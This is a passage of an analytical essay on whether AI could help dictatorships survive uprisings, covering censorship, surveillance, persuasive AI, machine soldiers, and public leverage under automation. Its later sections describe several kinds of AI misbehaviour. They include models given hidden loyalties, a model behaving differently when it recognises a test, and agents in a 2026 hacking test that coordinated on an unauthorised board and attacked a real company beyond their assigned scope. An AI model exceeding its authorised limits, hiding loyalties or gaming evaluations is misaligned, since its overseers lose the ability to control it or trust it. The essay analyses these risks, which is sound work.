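King, Pan and Roberts later estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of them changed the subject or praised the country instead of arguing with critics. Roberts calls this flooding and distinguishes it from fear, which relies on threats, and friction, which makes information slow or awkward to reach. Flooding and friction are less obvious than an arrest, so people have less reason to suspect there is something worth finding.

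AI should make all of this cheaper. In the early 2010s, thousands of employees did much of the censorship by hand, and Karpa and colleagues report that machine learning had begun to assist or replace them by 2021. Language models can also write large numbers of posts that don't obviously repeat one another. But these posts help a government only if people still read them, and readers may leave a site that is full of them.

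A sudden block can backfire. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many users installed virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another country, to keep sharing pictures. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that these users then went on to other blocked sites and came across political material they hadn't been looking for. Karpa and colleagues call this the gateway effect. Blocking only political content would have given far fewer people a reason to learn to evade censorship. Nepal's 2025 ban on social media led more directly to street protests.

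Better AI might help a government avoid this mistake, because it could remove individual posts within seconds and leave the rest of a popular service alone. But it would first need to recognise the dangerous posts, and people avoiding censorship keep inventing new ways to say the same thing.

### China in November 2022

On 13 October 2022, Peng Lifa hung banners from a bridge in Beijing calling for an end to Covid lockdowns and the removal of Xi Jinping. Police detained him almost immediately, and censors tried to remove every trace of the protest. In the threshold model's terms, the police had caught the person with a threshold of 0, and nobody nearby followed him.

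Six weeks later, on 24 November, a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for delaying the rescue, which officials denied. Videos spread faster than censors could delete them, and over the next few days crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and other cities, and on many university campuses. People held up blank sheets of paper, an obvious complaint that contained no words for censors to search for. Some repeated slogans from Peng's banners, and some in Shanghai shouted for Xi and the Communist Party to step down.

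China had hundreds of millions of cameras by then, and the pandemic had given its government unusually detailed data on where people went. None of this prevented the protests. The lockdowns had angered many people at once, including people security agencies had no reason to watch. Millions also knew from their own confinement that others felt the same way, so censors couldn't easily hide how widespread the discontent was.

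The technology was much more useful to the police after the first weekend. They used phone location data to contact people who had been near a protest, and face recognition to identify some who had covered their faces. Officers stopped pedestrians and searched their phones for VPNs and foreign apps. With police all over the protest sites, attempts to gather again mostly failed. Over the following weeks, the police quietly detained some participants, including several young women who had attended a vigil in Beijing.

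On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. The protests probably hastened this decision, but the virus was already spreading out of control and the lockdowns were damaging the economy, so the policy might not have lasted much longer anyway. The government seems to have met the protesters' most popular demand while also identifying people who had protested.

Most participants wanted the lockdowns to end, which the government could grant without giving up power, so this was not a full attempt at revolution. Still, the protests show that a surveillance state can be taken by surprise. They also suggest that surveillance may be better at stopping a second protest than a first, since participants had good reason to think the police now knew who they were. But if a first protest had been large enough to win over officials or soldiers, there might have been nobody left to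 give the police orders.

### Can AI make people loyal?

Surveillance can make people afraid to oppose a government, but the government would be safer if it could persuade them not to want to. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. In another test, it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

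These results are impressive, and the donations are stronger evidence than survey answers because people gave something up to make them. AI also seems able to change political opinions. In earlier experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with language models moved opinions on many political issues. Changes in training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

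Preventing an uprising is harder than persuading the people in these experiments, who had agreed to take part and had little reason to fear or distrust the system they were talking to. A person may change their mind about a policy they had hardly considered, or give a small sum to a good cause, without becoming any more willing to defend a president whose police have beaten their brother. Friends, prices and power cuts also influence people, and no chatbot controls those. The opposition can use persuasive AI too, unless the government can keep it from them.

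An experiment on loyalty would also be hard to interpret, because people in a dictatorship who say that a conversation made them more loyal might only have become more careful. Kuran's theory implies that the government itself would have trouble telling the difference, so it could spend heavily on propaganda that only taught people which answer to give.

Propaganda can discourage dissent even if it doesn't convince anyone that the government is good. Haifeng Huang surveyed Chinese university students for a 2015 study and found that those who knew more of the state's propaganda weren't more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was better at keeping control and were less willing to take part in dissent. His explanation is that a government shows its power by filling every channel with dull slogans. AI could cheaply reinforce this message by creating crowds of fake supporters online,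 which would make people who privately hate the government think they were more alone than they are.

AI might also deter protest through private conversation. If most people asked an AI assistant for advice, a government that controlled the assistant could make it discourage them from attending a protest by mentioning the legal risks or saying that few others were likely to come. That would raise their thresholds for joining without changing their opinion of the government. No published experiment seems to have tested this on people deciding whether to join a real uprising, for ethical reasons.

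### What frightened people hide from their rulers

Rulers who frighten people into silence also lose information. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that this limits what AI can do for a dictatorship. A system that predicts dissent learns from what people write and do. If critics know that an angry post can lead to a visit from the police, they will write something harmless or nothing, and their data will look like loyal citizens' data. More repression then makes the data less informative, and collecting more of the same data doesn't solve the problem.

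*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, accepts that digital surveillance can identify opponents and discourage people from speaking freely, at least in the short run. It is much more sceptical that AI can predict and prevent opposition on a large scale. One difficulty is that potential rebels are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of ten million would start a protest, and that an AI system flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 990 of the 1,000 along with almost 100,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would start a protest.

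The police could make the system stricter about whom it flags, but then they would miss more of the real organisers. If they act on every name it flags, they will harass many loyal people and perhaps turn some of them into opponents. The essay describes China as swinging between tighter control and abrupt loosening, which it calls "threshold whiplash". It also urges opponents to challenge the "panopticon bluff", the impression that the state sees more than it does. If much of the deterrence depends on that impression, it could weaken quickly once people saw others protest and go unpunished.

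Yang's argument applies more to what people say than to records of what they do. It is easy to write a loyal post but much harder to hide where you sleep, whom you meet and when you turn off your phone. A government can learn a lot about existing networks of activists from such records, even if all the activists lie about their opinions. And the mass detentions in Xinjiang suggest that some governments wouldn't much mind 100,000 false alarms.

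Data about movements and contacts are less useful for predicting a cascade, because a government would need to know what millions of people would do if they saw their neighbours protesting. Most of them have never had to decide, and a massacre or a deadly fire might change their reactions overnight. More capable AI could estimate these reactions better, for instance by analysing far more private conversations than human staff could, but some uncertainty would remain because the people themselves don't know what they would do.

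East Germany shows that even good information may not be enough. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. The informers reported what people said to friends and colleagues, which was less guarded than what they said in public, and the Stasi knew who many of the opposition's leaders were. But once 70,000 people were on the streets of Leipzig, arresting those leaders would not have dispersed the crowd, and the government needed men who were willing to shoot.

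## Could machines replace soldiers who might refuse to fire?

The machines of late 2026 can't replace soldiers who might refuse to fire, because they still need people to operate them, repair them and make arrests. Machines able to do everything a soldier does would close off one of the main ways crowds have won. Uprisings often succeed because soldiers refuse to fire or change sides. The argument is that machines would do neither, so a ruler with enough of them would not have to fear a crowd. There is good evidence that defection matters, although the best-known estimate of its effect is shaky. It is less certain that machines would obey, and no government is known to have nearly enough of them.

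### How much defection matters

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth used data on 323 armed and unarmed campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to estimate how defection affects a campaign's chances. They counted only large-scale breakdowns in the execution of a government's orders, not individual desertions. Such a breakdown in the security forces multiplied an unarmed campaign's odds of success by about 46, but had no clear effect for armed campaigns. Across all the campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, it multiplied the odds by 4.4.

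The factor of 46 applies to the odds of success against failure, so it doesn't make a campaign 46 times as likely to win. Ignoring partial successes, it would raise a 35% chance of winning to about 96%. Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book puts the effect at a 60% higher probability of success, according to the E-International Relations review *Why Civil Resistance Works*. If that means 60 percentage points, 35% would become 95%, close to the first estimate, but if it means a relative increase, 35% would become only 56%.

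The larger estimate also comes from only 94 unarmed campaigns, and it may partly reverse cause and effect. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded whether a defection happened at any time before the campaign ended. Soldiers who think their ruler is about to fall have a reason to abandon him, so the campaign's success probably caused some of these defections. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data can't establish what caused what.

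Large-scale defections occurred in only about 52% of the successful unarmed campaigns, but some of the other 48% also depended on doubts about whether the troops would obey. In Leipzig in 1989, nobody gave the order to fire, so there was no disobedience to record. A ruler who suspects that his soldiers would refuse to fire may give up without ordering them to. Machines that he trusted would remove that suspicion, so fewer than 48% of these campaigns might have succeeded against an army of machines.

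### Why armies change sides

In *The Role of the Military* (2011), Zoltan Barany, a political scientist at the University of Texas, compared how armies responded in six Arab countries where uprisings led to considerable bloodshed that year. All six rulers ordered their forces to suppress the protests, including with lethal force, so Barany rejects the idea that the rulers who fell were the ones who couldn't bear to kill people. The regular army backed the uprising in Tunisia and Egypt, split in Libya and Yemen, and fired on the demonstrators in Syria and Bahrain.

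Tunisia's president, Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, had kept the army small and poorly funded and relied on a much larger police force. When the police lost control of the streets, he ordered General Rachid Ammar to send troops to support them. Ammar refused and soon put his men between the police and the protesters. The army had little to gain from saving a government that had neglected it.

Egypt's army was far more privileged. It ran factories, farms and tourist businesses, and received $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. Its generals avoided taking sides for two and a half weeks before they pushed Mubarak out. They despised the son he wanted to succeed him and resented the favours he gave to the police and security forces, which had perhaps 1.4 million people. Barany thinks that even if the generals had wanted to shoot, many of their officers and conscripts would probably have refused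 because they had so many ties to the rest of society. He later told KGOU (2016), a public radio station in Oklahoma, that a conscript army is much less likely to shoot people than a volunteer one.

Bahrain's ruling family is Sunni and most Bahrainis are Shia, so the family had built an army of Sunnis and recruited some of its officers and sergeants from abroad. That army stayed loyal, and a thousand Saudi troops and five hundred police from the United Arab Emirates came to help. In Libya, Muammar Qadhafi had survived four attempts by army officers to remove him. He neglected the regular army and favoured paramilitary units, many of them under his relatives. When the uprising began, he handed out cash and held the families of unit commanders hostage, but the units around Benghazi still defected almost completely.

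Rulers have long tried to build forces that won't defect, but their methods are costly and unreliable. Favouring one branch of the forces offends another, and a ruler who wants foreign recruits has to find them. Barany (2013), in *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions*, argues that an uprising can seldom succeed unless the army supports it or at least stays neutral. He lists many lines along which a force can split, including religion, age, rank, and the divide between elite and ordinary units. Machines would not have the religious loyalties or family ties to protesters that can lead soldiers to refuse orders.

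### Madagascar, October 2025

In Madagascar, one army unit was enough to bring down President Andry Rajoelina. Protests over water and power cuts began on 25 September 2025 and turned against him. The United Nations counted at least 22 deaths in the unrest. Rajoelina said only 12 people had died, all of them looters and vandals.

On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, the unit that handles the army's personnel, administration and technical services, released a video appeal. Dakaractu's *Des soldats malgaches rejoignent les milliers de manifestants à Antananarivo* reports that they asked the army, gendarmes and police to refuse to be paid to shoot "our friends, our brothers and our sisters". They also admitted that they had chosen to carry out orders, "even illegal ones", instead of protecting the public, according to Reporter.gr's *Μαδαγασκάρη σε κρίση*. So these soldiers had not been a reliable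 safeguard either, and they stopped obeying only after more than two weeks of protest.

That afternoon they drove out of their base with two armoured vehicles and opened the way to a symbolic square in the capital that gendarmes had blocked, according to allAfrica's *Un an après, le basculement du 11 octobre 2025 divise encore* (2026). Some of the police left when the soldiers arrived. The unit's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, said that gendarmes had shot one of his men dead, but there was no major battle. The next day CAPSAT claimed command of all the armed forces. The armed forces minister accepted its choice of army chief, saying "I give him my blessing", according to TRT World's *Madagascar endorses 'new army chief' backed by 'mutinying unit' siding with protesters*. Rajoelina fled the country, reportedly on a French military plane.

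The rest of the security forces probably had the weapons to stop two armoured vehicles, but they seem to have lacked confidence that anyone else would keep fighting for Rajoelina. Each commander had to guess what the others would do, much as people do when deciding whether to join a protest. CAPSAT had also led the mutiny that helped put Rajoelina in power in 2009, so the commanders had good reason to take it seriously.

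Soldiers who defect may want something different from the protesters. On 17 October Randrianirina was sworn in as president. A year later the youth movement had split, and one early activist complained to the French broadcaster RFI of a "leadership war" that had brought back the old politicians. An army of obedient machines would have prevented both the mutiny that saved the uprising and the military takeover that followed.

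### Iran, January 2026

Iran's forces stayed loyal and killed thousands of people. Protests began on 28 December 2025 after the currency collapsed and grew into a mass movement against the Islamic Republic. The rallies of 8 and 9 January were the biggest in recent years, according to Prothom Alo's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* (2026). Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran* (2026) describes massacres of protesters, mainly on those two days, in the deadliest repression Amnesty has recorded in Iran in decades of research. Members of the Revolutionary Guards and their Basij militia, police and plain-clothes agents took part in the repression. Amnesty verified videos of security forces firing rifles and shotguns from streets and rooftops, often at people's heads and torsos.

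Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of more than ten. The Iranian government admitted to 3,117 deaths, including members of its own forces, according to Mint's *Iran admits 3,000 protest deaths*. *The Crimson Winter*, a fifty-day record by the American-based rights group HRANA, confirms 7,007 deaths, including 6,488 adult protesters, 236 children and 207 members of the military and government forces. HRANA was still reviewing another 11,744 cases, which would bring the total to 18,751 if it confirmed them all. A British government bulletin, *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*, gives estimates of about 12,000 to 20,000 deaths by mid-January. Iran International, an opposition-leaning television channel based abroad, claimed more than 36,500 for 8 and 9 January alone, but L'Orient Today's *Rights group says confirmed protesters death toll nears 6000* notes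 that nobody could immediately verify this figure.

The official figure is almost certainly too low. HRANA's confirmed count is more than twice as high, and Mint reports that independent investigations have supported HRANA's past figures. The highest claim is much harder to assess because it relies on documents and sources that outsiders couldn't check, and the government had cut off nearly all internet access on 8 January. In July, Amnesty International's *Lack of International Justice Six Months After January Protest Massacres* (2026) still gave the number only as "thousands". That is enough to show that many people were willing to shoot at crowds. No unit is known to have changed sides as CAPSAT did.

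Barany argues that officers with a record of serious abuses are more likely to stay with a government, which helps explain the loyalty of Iran's forces. They had already used lethal force against protesters in 2019 and 2022, and a new government might put their officers on trial. The Islamic Republic also knew how much an army's neutrality could matter, because it took power in February 1979 after the shah's generals declared themselves neutral. Within months it created the Revolutionary Guards as a separate force. This time, state media called the protesters rioters backed by the United States and Israel, which may have made it easier to shoot them. Libyan soldiers in 2011 also said their officers had told them they were fighting foreign-inspired terrorists.

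Iran shows that a government can survive a huge uprising without replacing its soldiers with machines. Machines would have added little to Iran's firepower on those two days, but they would have greatly helped a ruler with less dependable troops, such as Rajoelina. If machine forces became available, governments that now hesitate to order a massacre could become more willing to order one, as Iran's was.

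### Loyal to whom?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines whether machines would obey. The paper considers AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to take over a country and can run robots that fully replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledges that this is far beyond the AI of 2025. The paper focuses mainly on small groups that use AI to seize power, but the same robot forces could defend a ruler already in power.

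In Forethought's simplest scenario, a head of state gets machines that are openly loyal to him. Heads of state are often the formal commanders of the armed forces, so he could present this loyalty as the ordinary chain of command. During a war scare, the military might deploy the machines before anyone had decided how they should respond to an illegal order from him. He would not need to control all of them, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when others did not intervene.

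The machines could also have a hidden loyalty to someone else. The head of an AI company might have its systems secretly train their successors to serve him, and those successors might later design or control military robots. Forethought thinks this kind of deception is still basic and easy to detect but could become very hard to find, especially if one company were far ahead of its auditors. A few people might also gain exclusive access to the best AI and use it to hack into an army's machines or secretly build their own force.

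Machines might therefore turn against a ruler, though probably not in response to protesters. A robot secretly built to obey someone else would change sides when that person ordered it to, regardless of how large or peaceful the protest was. A ruler might have good reason to fear the manufacturer of his machines, but this would give the public no power over him.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

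Forethought proposes several safeguards. Developers would train military AI to obey the law and refuse orders to break it. No single person would control enough machines to stage a coup, either because different officers commanded separate groups or because large operations needed approval from several people. Governments would buy from several suppliers, so that one company couldn't build hidden loyalties into the whole force. People would also keep a remote off-switch that didn't depend on the AI's judgement. More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic insurrection.

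A rule to follow the law works only if it is clear what the law requires. On 14 October 2025, Rajoelina dissolved Madagascar's National Assembly. The same day, 130 of its 163 members voted to remove him, and he said their session had no legal basis. The constitutional court would normally have had to approve his removal, but Randrianirina then announced he was dissolving it, as Observador's *Militares anunciam tomada do poder após destituição do Presidente em Madagáscar* (2025) reports. A robot trained to follow the law would have had to choose between three rival authorities. Forethought recognises this problem and recommends that independent groups test military AI in many such situations before anyone deploys it.

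In a dictatorship the rule may not help even when the law is clear, because the dictator can change the law. The ban on firing at citizens avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the law permits. A ruler who wanted to shoot protesters would still have to find people willing to do it. But a ruler who planned to use machines against his own public wouldn't buy ones with this ban, or would try to remove it. Forethought limits its analysis of safeguards to democracies, although it thinks many of the principles apply more widely. The safeguards seem most useful where courts, legislators and companies can still insist on them before a would-be dictator has control.

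Training machines to refuse differs from giving soldiers a conscience, because thousands of machines may run the same AI and refuse together. Suppose a ruler has 20,000 soldiers and needs 10,000 of them to fire. If 30% refuse and their refusal doesn't spread, he still has 14,000. If he instead has 20,000 machines all running one model, and there is a 30% chance that the model will refuse, then there is a 30% chance that none of them will fire.

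A ruler could reduce the risk that a model would refuse to fire by testing it on thousands of simulated crowds beforehand and retraining it until it always fired. The model might still recognise a simulation and behave differently in front of a real crowd. The ruler couldn't prepare soldiers this way, because ordering them to rehearse a massacre might start the mutiny he was trying to prevent.

### Can developers control their strongest agents?

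In 2026, AI companies could not reliably keep their most capable agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) within the limits the companies had set. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that tests agents, examines an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was running about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a hacking test. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined an attack on a real company, Hugging Face.

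More capable models were not necessarily more obedient. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. In simulations, it attacked targets outside its assigned task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). That month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

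This should alarm a cautious ruler, because agents that break into the wrong company during a test might attack the wrong building during an uprising. The July incident also shows that many copies of a model can go wrong together, so a ruler would have reason to fear this in an army that runs on one model.

But this is weak evidence that machines would spare a crowd. METR thought that the agents in July were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. They exceeded their limits to reach a goal, which is different from refusing to fire, as the soldiers who saved past uprisings did. A ruler who wants an empty square may mind excessive force less than refusal, at least until a massacre brings more people out. And OpenAI could delay its product, but a ruler with a crowd outside his palace might use whatever he had. Control may also improve, since developers have strong commercial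 reasons to improve it. The unreliability of 2026's agents may therefore delay machine armies, but it's poor long-term protection for the public.

### What police and armies use now

Governments already use drones and robots against crowds, mostly under human control. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border in 2018. Chinese police have sent robots on patrol, often alongside officers. Tehran residents described drones flying over a quiet city a few days after the massacres, according to Okezone's *Korban Tewas Demonstrasi Iran Tembus 3.000 Orang, Akses Internet Mulai Terdeteksi* (2026). A drone can show police where people are gathering, but officers still have to go there.

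In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves through the last few hundred metres of an attack after a pilot has chosen the target, which helps when the enemy jams the radio link. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions using only drones and ground robots, though human operators controlled them remotely. A UN panel reported in 2021 that weapons used in Libya the year before could attack without a link to an operator, but it didn't clearly establish that they had chosen and killed anyone on their own. There is no well-documented case of a government letting a machine choose whom to shoot in a crowd of its own citizens.

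So far, armed drones mostly move soldiers away from the street rather than replace them. That could still weaken an uprising, because a remote pilot doesn't have to face the crowd as soldiers did at the barricades Engels described. A ruler can also choose pilots more carefully than a whole regiment, and could hire them abroad. He would need far fewer pilots if each could direct ten drones, but small attack drones have usually needed at least one pilot each, along with people to arm, launch and repair them.

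Shooting is also only part of repression. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* reports that by 28 January 2026 a rights group had recorded 42,324 arrests, or about 1,300 a day since the protests began, and that another 11,026 people had received summonses from security agencies. Amnesty International's *Iran authorities unleash heavily militarized clampdown hide protest massacres* says the authorities also imposed night curfews, sent out armed patrols and harassed the families of the dead. The worst of the killing took two days, but the rest of the crackdown took weeks and needed people to drive the vans, guard the cells and question the prisoners, which no robot of 2026 could do.

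### How many machines would it take?

In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), RAND Corporation analyst James Quinlivan compared the size of security forces with the populations they had to control. Peaceful countries manage with a few police officers per 1,000 inhabitants. In the Malayan Emergency and in Northern Ireland, the British side used about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000. At that ratio, a country of 50 million people would need a force of one million.

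Robots could work longer hours than people. A week has 168 hours, so it takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours each to fill one post around the clock. If robots never rested, about 240,000 of them could therefore fill as many posts as a million people.

Omdia, a market-research firm, estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. At that rate, shipping 240,000 would take more than 18 years. If shipments doubled every year, the cumulative world total would pass 240,000 in 2029, but those robots would be spread across many countries. Most of the robots sold so far couldn't search a flat or arrest someone who resisted.

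The cost of replacing soldiers with robots could fall quickly. Forethought cites a rough estimate that buying and running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $18, filling 240,000 posts around the clock would cost about $38 billion a year, which is most of what South Korea, a rich country of about 50 million people, spends on its armed forces. At $1, it would cost about $2 billion a year, which the governments of many much poorer countries could afford.

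Drones are already far more numerous. Ukraine's government said that the country made about two million in 2024, twice the size of Quinlivan's force. But many of them were small aircraft that fly for less than an hour and destroy themselves when they hit a target. A drone like that can kill someone, but it can't guard a ministry overnight or check who lives in a house, so it shouldn't be counted as equivalent to a security officer.

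The comparison also fails because Quinlivan's ratio describes forces that had to control a whole country for years. A ruler facing an uprising may only need to hold the centre of his capital for a few weeks. By one account, Ukraine's government readied more than 10,000 troops against the crowds in Kyiv in 2004. A force of 10,000 machines is far more plausible than one of 240,000. It could matter even if the rest of the army were human, because the ruler would only need enough machines to make up for the troops he didn't trust.

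Even a high ratio of security forces to inhabitants may not keep a ruler in power. If Egypt's police and security apparatus really employed 1.4 million people, it had about 17 for every 1,000 inhabitants, close to Quinlivan's figure, and the country also had an army. Mubarak still fell after eighteen days of protests. A large force protects a ruler only if it obeys him, and labour-replacing AI might provide that obedience.

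Before then, even a small machine force would depend on people. If each technician could look after ten machines, a force of 10,000 would need 1,000 technicians. A ruler could choose them carefully, pay them very well, and probably keep them away from the crowd. But if most of them stopped work, many of the machines would soon be unusable.

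## Would people keep their leverage if their labour were not needed?

People would probably keep some leverage for a while, but they would have fewer ways to enforce their demands. Today they can hurt a government or an employer by refusing to work, pay taxes or serve in the army, and labour-replacing AI would make each refusal nearly harmless. They would still have votes, legal rights and perhaps property. Many of those rights date from times when rulers needed or feared the public, and nobody knows how long they would last if rulers no longer did. The closest evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue, and researchers disagree about what it shows.

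### When revolution pays

*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2005) presents the best-known model of why elites share power. The model divides society into a small rich elite that controls the government and a larger group of poorer citizens who have no vote but can overthrow it.

Suppose the elite receives a share θ of all income and the citizens receive the rest. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys a share μ of income, and the citizens divide what remains among themselves. They gain if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, or equivalently if θ is greater than μ. If the elite receives 40% of income and a revolution would destroy 30%, the citizens would go from 60% of the original total to 70%. If the elite received only 20%, the same revolution would take the citizens from 80% to 70%.

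The citizens can benefit without revolting, because an elite that would lose everything in a revolution prefers to give some income away. It needs to give only enough to make revolution not worthwhile for them, which in the first example is about ten percentage points of national income. Taxes waste some money, so in some cases even the tax that gives the citizens the most would not be enough, and they revolt anyway.

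*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this logic to explain why most Western countries widened the vote in the nineteenth century. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the reform of 1832, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) points out that countries with heavily armed publics are not noticeably more democratic, and concludes that fear of revolt was probably not the driving force. But gun ownership is a poor measure of how much rulers fear a crowd, since most crowds that succeeded in recent decades had no guns. Aidt and Jensen's finding that revolutions in neighbouring countries led to wider suffrage is more direct evidence, and it supports the model.

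### When a revolution might fail

Acemoglu and Robinson assume here that a revolution always succeeds. AI is most likely to break that assumption, so the extension below adds a chance of success, p. The extension and its numbers are only an illustration, not part of their model.

Suppose that a failed attempt leaves the citizens with nothing. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and success gives them 1 − μ, trying is worthwhile when p(1 − μ) is greater than 1 − θ. In all three cases below, a revolution destroys 30% of income.

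| Elite's share (θ) | Chance of success (p) | Expected share from revolting | Share from staying at home | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.10 | Yes |

The second case could represent a partly automated society. The owners of the machines receive twice the elite's previous share, and better surveillance and weapons have made a successful uprising unlikely. Revolt is no longer worth the risk for citizens, even though their share has fallen from 60% to 20%. In the third case, their share has halved to 10%, and they have so little left to lose that a one-in-five chance of success is worth taking.

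The citizens still have less power in the third case than in the first, because the elite can prevent the revolt by raising the citizens' share from 10% to 14%. In general, the smallest share the elite can leave them without making revolt worthwhile is p(1 − μ). This minimum was 63% in the first case and is 14% in the other two, and it falls to zero as p does. A desperate public may therefore revolt more readily but still gain very little by threatening to.

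A small share can still be a high income. If AI made the economy ten times larger, 14% of it would be more than twice as much as 63% of the old one. People could be much richer than they are today but have far less say over whether they stayed that way.

These results depend heavily on what is assumed about failure. In discussing why individuals join revolutions, Acemoglu and Robinson suppose instead that people who fail keep their old income minus the cost of taking part. If that cost is a share c of national income, an attempt is worthwhile when p(θ − μ) is greater than c. The value of p(θ − μ) is 0.09 in the first case, 0.10 in the second and 0.12 in the third, so the second society is now slightly more prone to revolt than the first. A very unequal country with a strong government may therefore be stable or unstable depending on what happens to people who lose. Governments that can identify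 most of a crowd afterwards can make losing much worse, which brings conditions closer to the harsher assumption.

The illustration also treats the citizens as one person, so it leaves out the free-rider problem. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how revolutionaries have dealt with this problem by rewarding only those who take part. Their example, drawn from Samuel Popkin's research, is the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement in Vietnam. It gave land to peasants who cooperated, even though the party favoured collective farms. It is harder to see how rebels would divide a data centre than an estate. They could promise shares in it, but a promised share is worth less than actual land because the movement might not win.

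Finally, μ would probably not stay at 0.3. If revolutionaries captured automated factories intact, they could keep them running without waiting for millions of people to go back to work, so a revolution might destroy less than it does now. But the owners might be able to lock or wipe the machines first. If doing so destroyed 90% of income, even a certain victory would leave the revolutionaries better off only if the elite had held more than 90% of income before the revolution.

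### Promises that nobody can enforce

The second part of the model explains why elites have given people the vote and not just money. The public has the same reason as soldiers after a war to doubt that a rich elite will keep paying. The chance to revolt comes during a war or a slump and then passes, and no court can enforce the elite's promises afterwards, because the elite controls the courts. Giving people the vote solves this problem by letting those who benefit from redistribution decide whether it continues.

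The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) notes an exception in its background paper for the Nobel prize in economics that Acemoglu and Robinson shared that year. If the poor are organised well enough to threaten revolution often, an elite can credibly promise redistribution without giving up power, because it will soon face the same threat again. The Academy's example is Bismarck's social insurance for German workers, which came without any extension of the vote. The example is imperfect because German men could already vote for a national parliament, though that parliament couldn't dismiss the government.

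A public that expected to lose its leverage to AI would be in the opposite position from those German workers. Suppose it could still win an uprising this year but never again, and the elite offers everyone a generous income for life if they don't revolt. The elite could stop paying next year without consequences, so the offer is worth about one year's income. By the model's logic, the public should use its remaining leverage to get something harder to take back than a payment.

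*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) models how the elite can take back the vote through a coup. This is more tempting in very unequal countries, where voters want to tax the rich more heavily, and such countries may swing back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. The elite also have a reason to avoid a coup, because the disruption destroys part of everyone's income, including their own. Labour-replacing AI could make voters' position worse. It would probably raise inequality, an automated economy might keep running through a coup, and the public would have less chance of reversing it.

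### What strikes and taxes are worth

In the autumn of 1978, tens of thousands of Iranian oil workers went on strike, and by the end of December production had fallen from nearly six million barrels a day to a small fraction of that. The strikers were roughly one in a thousand Iranians, and they cut off most of the government's income. The shah left the country in January. Enormous crowds were also in the streets, so the strike didn't bring him down alone, but it shows how much damage a small group can do by refusing to work, and that a government funded by oil can still depend on workers.

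A strike gives workers leverage only if the employer can't replace them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the general case that people would lose influence as AI took over their work, and they expect unions to lose leverage because strikers could be replaced. The loss would start before anyone was dismissed, because an employer who could install machines within a month would have little reason to settle a strike that might last two.

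Taxes give people leverage in a less obvious way, because people can respond to heavy taxes by producing less or hiding what they produce. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences includes this in its version of the model. As an invented example, suppose people can earn 100 in the formal economy, where the government can tax everything, or 60 informally, where it can reach only half. If the government takes all it can, people work informally. They keep 30, the government gets 30, and nobody produces the other 40. A 50% tax on formal work would give each side 50. But people don't believe a promise to stop at half, because the government could take everything once they had moved into formal work.

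The government loses 20 in this example because nobody trusts it, which gives it a reason to accept a parliament or a court that can make it keep its promises. If machines brought in another 1,000, the 20 would matter little to it. Governments are far from this point now. In the average rich country, income taxes on individuals and social insurance contributions provide about half of all tax revenue, and most of that comes from wages.

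People also have some leverage as customers, but automated companies would have little need to keep the public rich enough to buy their products. If a company pays $100 in tax, the government gives the money to people, and they spend all of it on the company's goods, which cost $60 to make, the company is $60 worse off than if it had done nothing. It would do better to sell to other companies, to the government or to rich people. Companies that sell mass-market goods would still want other companies to pay the tax, so businesses might be divided over a universal income, but they would have no common interest in one.

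### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues combine these losses into a broader argument. They think governments, economies and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work. This dependence on human work is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. For example, a government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, whether or not anyone votes for them.

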